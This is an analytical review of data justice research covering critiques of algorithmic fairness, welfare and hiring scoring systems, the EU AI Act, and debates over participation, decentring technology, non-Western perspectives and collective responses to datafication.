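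This is a good reply in principle, but Narayanan concedes that researchers seldom work this way. Fairness definitions usually apply to one decision system at a time, so they don't cover who has to face the system at all. Narayanan's example is software that scores job applicants on video interviews or simple games. Employers use it mostly for shop and call-centre jobs and rarely to hire the engineers who build such tools. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has let outsiders check whether the scores predict job performance. When journalists tested one video tool, adding a bookshelf to the background raised the candidate's score.

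Narayanan therefore wants to study the whole organisation that makes the decisions, including its staff and appeals process. Some of the research he recommends is highly quantitative. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. Their answers implied that even a short detention is so harmful that no existing risk tool can identify defendants dangerous enough to justify it. This is a fundamental objection to scoring defendants that doesn't depend on differences between racial groups. Juan Carlos Perdomo has shown that, under certain conditions, a welfare programme does more good by spending on more recipients than on better predictions of who is neediest.

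Measuring a gap still doesn't show what to do about it. Suppose the invented city has 20,000 tax filers and 95 percent of them are honest. It could treat them like the claimants by scoring them too, which would wrongly flag another 1,900 people. Or it could stop scoring anyone. Both policies remove the inequality, but a critic of surveillance would accept only the second. Narayanan thinks choices like this should be made through democratic politics, and that fairness researchers have done too little to change public opinion.

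He also doubts the claim, common among critics of fairness, that small improvements hold back deeper reform. The claim is hard to test, and his evidence is mainly that hiring companies have used bias audits for publicity while avoiding harder questions.

In *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination*, Naudts (2024) tries to connect fairness research to an account of social structure. The article appeared at the main academic conference on algorithmic fairness. It draws on Iris Marion Young, who argued that justice requires that people can develop their abilities, which oppression prevents, and have a say in the rules they live under, which domination prevents.

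Young described five forms of oppression: exploitation, powerlessness, marginalisation, cultural imperialism and violence. Naudts looks for each in data systems. Cultural imperialism, for example, occurs when a dominant group makes its experience the norm. Airport scanners built around a fixed idea of the human body are one case, because they can mark transgender travellers as a security threat. Naudts also calls some fraud detection programs stigmatising, because they repeat the prejudice that poor people are more likely to commit financial crimes. This criticism would apply to the invented city even if its software never made a mistake.

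Naudts does not use "oppression" for every disadvantage that software causes. An algorithm might categorize people by their habit of shopping late at night and treat them unfairly because of it. They would have a real complaint, but they would be an oppressed group in Young's sense only if they also faced lasting barriers elsewhere in life. The distinction is useful because it gives people who already face such barriers a stronger claim on public attention and money.

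In this account, fairness metrics remain useful for local problems, but regulators should make companies publish who takes the decisions, help groups that want to challenge those decisions, and accept that some systems should not exist. Naudts also keeps the individual's right to contest a decision, since people don't always share their group's views. The combination is sensible, but Naudts doesn't say what to do when an individual's interest conflicts with the group's.

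### Dencik's diagnosis

Dencik brought many of these criticisms together in 2025. She argues that the main European responses to datafication have turned justice into a matter for individuals and markets. In her account, data subjects are left to claim their rights individually, and companies present ethics as a way to win customers' trust.

She sees the same pattern in the EU's AI Act, which sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. In her view, policymakers look for the danger in technical features such as opacity or biased data. They then prescribe impact assessments, better data and corrections to the algorithm, which allow the market in AI to keep growing. A commentary on the legal blog Transformative Private Law supports part of this view by identifying two main ideas behind EU data law, that people should control information about themselves and that data is a commodity for a common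 market.

The diagnosis fits some of the evidence better than the rest. The AI Act bans the practices in its highest tier, including some kinds of social scoring, and a ban is hard to describe as a market solution. Narayanan calls the Act's approach to accountability for high-risk systems comprehensive, but warns that it could end in "compliance theater". Dencik herself reports that trade unions have claimed data rights to give workers more control over their jobs, which shows, as the SyRI case does, that people can use individual rights for a collective purpose. Her article interprets general trends using chosen examples, so it shows that the individual and market approach is common, but not how far it displaces the collective one she prefers.

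Dencik also mentions that some people think the technology industry benefits from talk of existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, because such talk draws attention away from present harm. She cites a newspaper interview with Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that warnings about catastrophe draw attention away from AI's immediate harms. They ran three survey experiments in which a total of 10,800 participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them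 more.

This is good evidence that such headlines don't distract the public, at least in the short run. Naudts raises the separate possibility that companies could use the idea of a long-term threat to steer regulators away from rules on present harms. The experiments don't test that, and legislators have limited time even if voters can worry about both at once.

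## Objections to the framework and its authors' answers

An official who accepted the whole case against ethics codes, data rights and bias audits would still have to decide whether to buy a particular scoring system. Allegheny County's tool, for example, narrowed a racial gap in investigations but also gave the county another use for its records about poor families. A data justice researcher can explain why both facts matter, but the framework has no rule for weighing them, so two officials could read the same book and make opposite decisions.

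### No test for decisions

In *Open data meets data justice*, Santoro, Chandrasekhar and Milan (2026) make a similar complaint about critical research on data governance in general. They cite the 2022 book among the work they build on. In their view, the gap between criticism and practical guidance is a problem because public administrators have both the duty and the tools to pursue equity.

Other versions of data justice offer more guidance. Linnet Taylor, who wrote the study of corporate ethics with Dencik, proposed three pillars in 2017. Richard Heeks, who studies technology in poorer countries, developed five dimensions with colleagues. *Governing artificial intelligence means governing data* (2025), by Taylor and three co-authors, turns Taylor's pillars into four benchmarks. The same writers had already used these benchmarks in *Governing data and artificial intelligence for all* (2022),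 a study for the European Parliament by Lopez Solano, Martin and colleagues.

| Version | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Taylor's pillars | Visibility (being represented in data while keeping one's privacy); engagement with technology (sharing its benefits and being free to refuse it); non-discrimination |
| Heeks's dimensions | Fair handling of data; fair results from its use; respect for data rights; the power relations around it; the overall distribution of gains and losses |
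| The 2025 benchmarks | Public infrastructure and public goods; inclusiveness; contestability and accountability; global responsibility |

The benchmarks are clear in some cases. Hackney's system for flagging families would fail on contestability, because people could not find out their own scores. But a council could build its own software, consult families, publish the method and let people appeal. It would then do well on most of the benchmarks and still could not decide from them alone whether to spend the money on social workers instead.

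Two of the four authors, Hintz and Dencik, have responded to the benchmarks. Hintz, in *Governing AI and the democratisation of governance* (2025), welcomes them for combining several criticisms in one usable framework. He adds that new institutions for managing data won't be enough, because governments choose political goals for their systems, such as catching benefit fraud rather than tax evasion. Dencik, in *What role can governance play in data justice?* (2025), calls the benchmarks "ambitious and considered" but thinks they will mean little unless they connect to political mobilisation. Both comments are about how to get criteria enforced, and neither helps the official choose.

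Dencik has a better reply in the article on rescuing data justice, where she draws on the economist Amartya Sen. Sen argued that a practical theory of justice must help people judge how to reduce injustice, and that describing a perfectly just society is not enough. Without a theory of ideal welfare data, people can still see that robo-debt was worse than having an official check each case first. This reply works when one option is clearly worse, but it doesn't settle Allegheny, where there are considerations for and against the tool. Comparing options also requires criteria, so the objection succeeds for close decisions. Redden, Dencik, Hintz and Treré could borrow Taylor's benchmarks for some of these without giving up anything important, since a benchmark does not require a fixed end goal.

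### Data at the centre

Gangadharan and Niklas (2019), in *Decentering technology in discourse on discrimination*, object that researchers who set out to study data may give it too large a role in the injustice they find. They direct this criticism at data justice research as a whole, and cite the 2016 article by Dencik, Hintz and Cable among other work. They accept that the field takes a wider view than algorithmic fairness, but think that both still "privilege technology".

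They interviewed 30 people from 28 European civil society organisations between August 2017 and March 2018. Four people in pilot interviews did not understand or identify with the terms "algorithmic discrimination" and "data-driven discrimination", so the researchers began asking more general questions about technology. Most interviewees still had no stories about automated systems. They talked about police violence against Roma, racism at work and poor people's lack of access to services.

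Data did come up, often in simple forms. Swedish police had created a local register of Roma that grew to cover the whole country. A Polish city tried to build a database of homeless people that shelters, police and courts could all use. In Britain, an agreement to share health service data with the Home Office led many migrants to avoid medical care. None of these cases involved sophisticated automation, and a better algorithm would not have helped.

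Interviewees said that Muslims and people of African descent had pushed for more data collection because official statistics ignored their situation. Digital rights groups were more wary of collection and spoke mainly about everyone's privacy. One of their representatives said, "We don't feel that we have a mandate to speak out against racism."

Gangadharan and Niklas conclude that research should begin and end with marginalised people's situation and treat technology as one of several ways institutions discriminate. They call this decentring technology. They don't reject technical work, but they point out that fair welfare software may not save a shrinking welfare state.

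The interviews are better evidence of what these organisations worry about than of how much harm data systems do. Gangadharan and Niklas spoke mostly to professional organisations, and finished interviewing just as the Cambridge Analytica scandal was drawing attention to the misuse of social media data. People also can't complain about a score they don't know exists, so someone has to look for hidden systems, and a researcher who starts from data is more likely to find them.

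The four authors took the criticism seriously. They introduced the journal issue in which it appeared, and Dencik and Hintz have both since endorsed decentring. Dencik accepts that the right definition of a problem, and its solution, may not be about data. She gives the example of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which uses an "algorithmic ecology" to place an algorithm among the institutions and ideologies that shape it and to ask whose interests it serves. Fenton (2023) similarly argues in *Understanding Civic Participation and Realizing Data Justice* that understanding participation requires looking at how society excludes citizens more generally.

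Their research has changed less than their theory. The *Data Harm Record*, the survey of British councils and the list of cancelled systems all start with a data system and look for its effects. A fully decentred study might start with families who lost support and compare the effect of scoring with that of budget cuts or a housing shortage. It might find that scoring mattered very little. The framework allows for that result, but most of the Lab's methods would probably not produce it.

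### Western origins

The objection about the West comes from *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2021), which the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, produced for the Global Partnership on AI, an international body. It calls the Data Justice Lab and Taylor's group at Tilburg the "first wave" of data justice scholarship and credits them with moving the debate beyond privacy and efficiency. But it says that Anglo-European academics defined both the problems and the possible remedies, with too little room for ideas of personhood and community from Ubuntu, Buddhist, Confucian and Indigenous traditions. It also reports a criticism that the early work concentrated on surveillance and the data economy, and so risked obscuring older forms of domination such as colonialism.

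A land register in India shows why this could matter. *Data Justice Stories* (Leslie, Briggs and colleagues, 2022) describes Bhoomi, a digital register in the state of Karnataka. Critics say it has disenfranchised Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, whose claims to land often rest on local and historical knowledge rather than official documents. The database can't easily accommodate that knowledge, which makes the claims easier for officials to dismiss. A researcher used to European welfare scoring might check who has access to the register and whether its entries are accurate, without asking why official documents count for more than local knowledge.

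The project proposed six "pillars" to widen the field:

- **Power:** find out who holds it in the collection and use of data, and challenge them.
- **Equity:** ask whether anyone should collect the data at all, since a flawless system can still serve an oppressive government.
- **Access:** share the benefits of data and the ability to use it, starting from people's material circumstances.
- **Identity:** question the categories into which data systems put people.
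- **Participation:** involve affected people on equal terms, and respect their refusal to take part in harmful projects.
- **Knowledge:** treat technical expertise as one kind of knowledge among several.

*Data Justice in Practice* (2022), the project's guide for developers, presents these as tools for critical reflection. They neither define data justice nor supply the missing test. The project's literature review, *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2022), calls data justice "contextually determined".

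Much of this overlaps with what the four authors had already written. Their 2019 article criticised the debate's focus on the United States and introduced research on India. That same year, Treré and Stefania Milan argued against assuming that datafication works the same way everywhere, and the institute's interim report lists their article among work that could enrich the field. Treré's chapter on de-Westernization in the 2022 book goes further by regarding all knowledge as a mixture, which lets him use Indigenous or Latin American ideas without treating them as pure alternatives to Western ones. This guards against assuming that a whole continent shares one set of values, a mistake the pillars could encourage.

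Leslie and colleagues argue that activists in many countries practised data justice before academics named it, which is a harder objection to answer. The First Nations Technology Council in Canada and the Digital Empowerment Foundation in India, for example, both date from 2002. The academic theory may still be right, and the objection itself comes from the Turing Institute in London, but this history is a good reason to treat such groups as sources of theory as well as case studies.

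Treré's answer is convincing as theory, but the evidence does not yet match it. All the cancelled systems that Redden and colleagues found were in North America, Europe, Australia or New Zealand, so their conclusions about why governments drop systems may not hold in countries with weaker courts or a less independent press.

### Who can participate

Akbari (2024), in *The politics of data justice*, considers countries without those freedoms. Many data justice projects propose participation as the remedy for injustice, but there has been little discussion of what participation could mean under authoritarian rule. The article criticises the field broadly and appeared in the same journal issue as the four authors' introduction on collectivity. An earlier conference abstract by Akbari (2024) cites their 2019 article as an example of research that discusses social and political aspects of datafication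 without placing them within political systems.

Akbari thinks many participatory proposals give dissatisfied people only two options, which the economist Albert Hirschman called exit (leaving an organisation) and voice (complaining). A refugee who has to give an iris scan to receive food would go hungry by leaving the system, and complaining could be dangerous if the authorities are hostile. Offering this choice also assumes that people are free and that datafication has left them unchanged. Akbari thinks datafication dehumanises people in a way that the language of privacy and digital harm cannot adequately describe. She draws on the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire to propose forms of teaching that help oppressed people reclaim their humanity.

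The Lab's own research in Britain, a democracy, supports part of this criticism. In *Civic Participation in the Datafied Society* (2022), Hintz, Dencik and colleagues studied how people there could influence public bodies' use of data. The three-year project included 64 interviews, according to Connected by Data's launch notice, also titled *Civic Participation in the Datafied Society* (2022).

Part of the research looked at "mini-publics", in which a cross-section of the population discusses a policy. In 2019 a citizens' jury in Manchester considered AI in criminal justice, recruitment and healthcare. The following year 100 people met in London to discuss health data, and a Citizens' Biometrics Council discussed facial recognition. People without technical training handled these subjects well and produced detailed proposals, which undermines the common excuse that the public can't understand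 such systems.

The organisers of mini-publics kept the power to decide. Mini-publics had the most direct effect when their task was narrow, but a narrow task also made them easier for the organisers to steer. Hintz and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which a public body uses a consultation to legitimise its policy. Often, public bodies did not consult at all. Almost all councils using risk-based verification for benefit claims thought they had no need to consult the public. Police in London and South Wales gave people some information about facial recognition but did not meaningfully use their views in making policy.

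Random selection could also leave the people at risk outvoted. If the invented city drew a jury of 15 at random from its 10,000 benefit claimants and 20,000 tax filers, about five members would be claimants, and the other ten could vote to keep scoring claimants. Reserving more seats for claimants would give them a stronger voice but make the jury less representative of the city. Hintz and colleagues recognise this conflict but do not resolve it.

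Hintz's answer in 2025 is to democratise governance. He wants citizens to have more control at every level, from individual AI applications to the norms behind policy, through protest and community campaigns as well as official juries. The 2022 report suggests something more specific, involving communities when a public body buys software, which would at least let people object before it signs a contract.

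This is a reasonable programme for Britain but not much of an answer to Akbari, because a government that imprisons its critics won't let them review its contracts. Hintz has written about authoritarian practices, but his article with Milan, announced in DATACTIVE's *NEW article out*, is about the liberal West. The protests, press investigations and lawsuits that helped to stop systems Redden studied are also harder or impossible under a dictatorship.

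Other parts of Akbari's criticism are less damaging. Organised protest is a form of voice in Hirschman's sense, so it is hard to see how any political movement could avoid the two categories entirely. Dehumanisation overlaps with what Fraser calls misrecognition, the denial of equal standing, which Dencik already includes in her account of justice. But Akbari's term puts more weight on how a system can damage someone's ability to take part, and a jury that simply invites everyone to speak would not repair that damage.

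### Absorption and collectivity

A critical idea can also fail once it becomes popular, because officials may adopt its vocabulary, leave out the parts that threaten them and present their existing plans as just. Akbari worries that international development organisations could do this to data justice. Redden, Dencik, Hintz and Treré raised a similar concern in 2019 when they asked whether "just data" might legitimise the structures they oppose.

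The six pillars show how an idea can weaken as others adopt it. In the Turing Institute's version, the knowledge pillar challenges the authority of experts. *From Community Network to Community Data* (2025), a paper on rural areas, summarises it as promoting literacy education so that communities can use available datasets. A village may need that education, and the change need not reflect bad faith. But under this summary, an agency could support "data justice" by running a computer course, without challenging the authority of experts.

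Dencik tries to prevent this by putting collectivity at the centre, treating both the harms of datafication and the responses to them as matters for groups and social relations. She takes the idea of a rescue from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who attacked John Rawls's theory of justice in *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008). Rawls applied his principles of justice mainly to a society's major institutions. Cohen objected that people's conduct matters too. If a talented surgeon refuses to work without an enormous salary, the resulting inequality may help the poor by keeping the surgeon at work, but it depends on the surgeon's choice to hold out.

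Dencik concludes that justice concerns relationships throughout society, not just public institutions. She adds a Marxist tradition, which criticises exploitation, and a feminist tradition, drawn largely from Young and Fraser, which she associates with empowerment.

Cohen's argument only partly supports Dencik's position. It gives a reason to judge what happens inside a company, but it is largely about individual choices and does not show that claims about data should belong to groups. Cohen also held that the most basic principles of justice don't depend on facts about the world, whereas Dencik wants to begin with existing social relations and people's experience of injustice. The feminist tradition supports her conclusion more directly.

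A workplace example supports collectivity better than Cohen's argument does. Suppose that on the production line Taylor and Dencik described, five people pack 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 boxes an hour. The average is 50, so the two below it lose their jobs. The remaining three average 55, so the person who packs 50 loses their job next. A right to inspect and correct personal data would not help this worker, because the figure is accurate. The worker is in danger because the employer compares colleagues and dismisses those below the average, and only the employer, the law or the workers acting together can change that rule.

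Dencik reports that many European trade unions are moving away from concentrating on data rights and towards organising workers and strengthening their influence over the workplace as a whole. She argues that workplaces with works councils (elected bodies that represent employees) or laws on shared decision-making are much better equipped to deal with datafication. She names Sweden and Germany, although the study she cites covers Germany and Norway. In Germany, an employer generally needs the works council's agreement, or a ruling from an arbitration board, to introduce technology that monitors employees' performance. The council could therefore stop the company from ranking packers, or let it use the figures for planning but not for dismissals.

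All four authors have taken up the theme of collectivity, though the argument that draws on Cohen is Dencik's. Their special issue on the subject grew out of a conference in Cardiff in June 2023. In its *Introduction*, Dencik, Hintz and colleagues (2025) ask what responses to datafication might look like "beyond the individualist paradigm".

Collective bodies can also be co-opted. Lopez Solano and colleagues report that large technology companies have used data trusts and similar arrangements, meant to manage data on a group's behalf, to gain control over data's public value. A union can also neglect some of its members, or bargain for them at the expense of agency staff. The German packers' council protects them through its legal power to withhold agreement, which a citizens' jury lacks.

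Benefit claimants are in a weaker position than the packers because they have no employer to bargain with and can't strike. They have organisations, such as the National Clients' Council, which joined the case against SyRI, but to have comparable power, they would need a law requiring the government to get their agreement before scoring them. Dencik's argument supports giving claimants more power, but she doesn't say whether that power should include a veto or what should happen if taxpayers disagree.

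Absorption may also be less of a threat than it was. In her commentary on the benchmarks, Dencik describes powerful interests that openly promote unrestricted AI development and have sidelined plans to govern it. Under those conditions, a government can ignore people who use the language of justice, so it has little reason to borrow that language.
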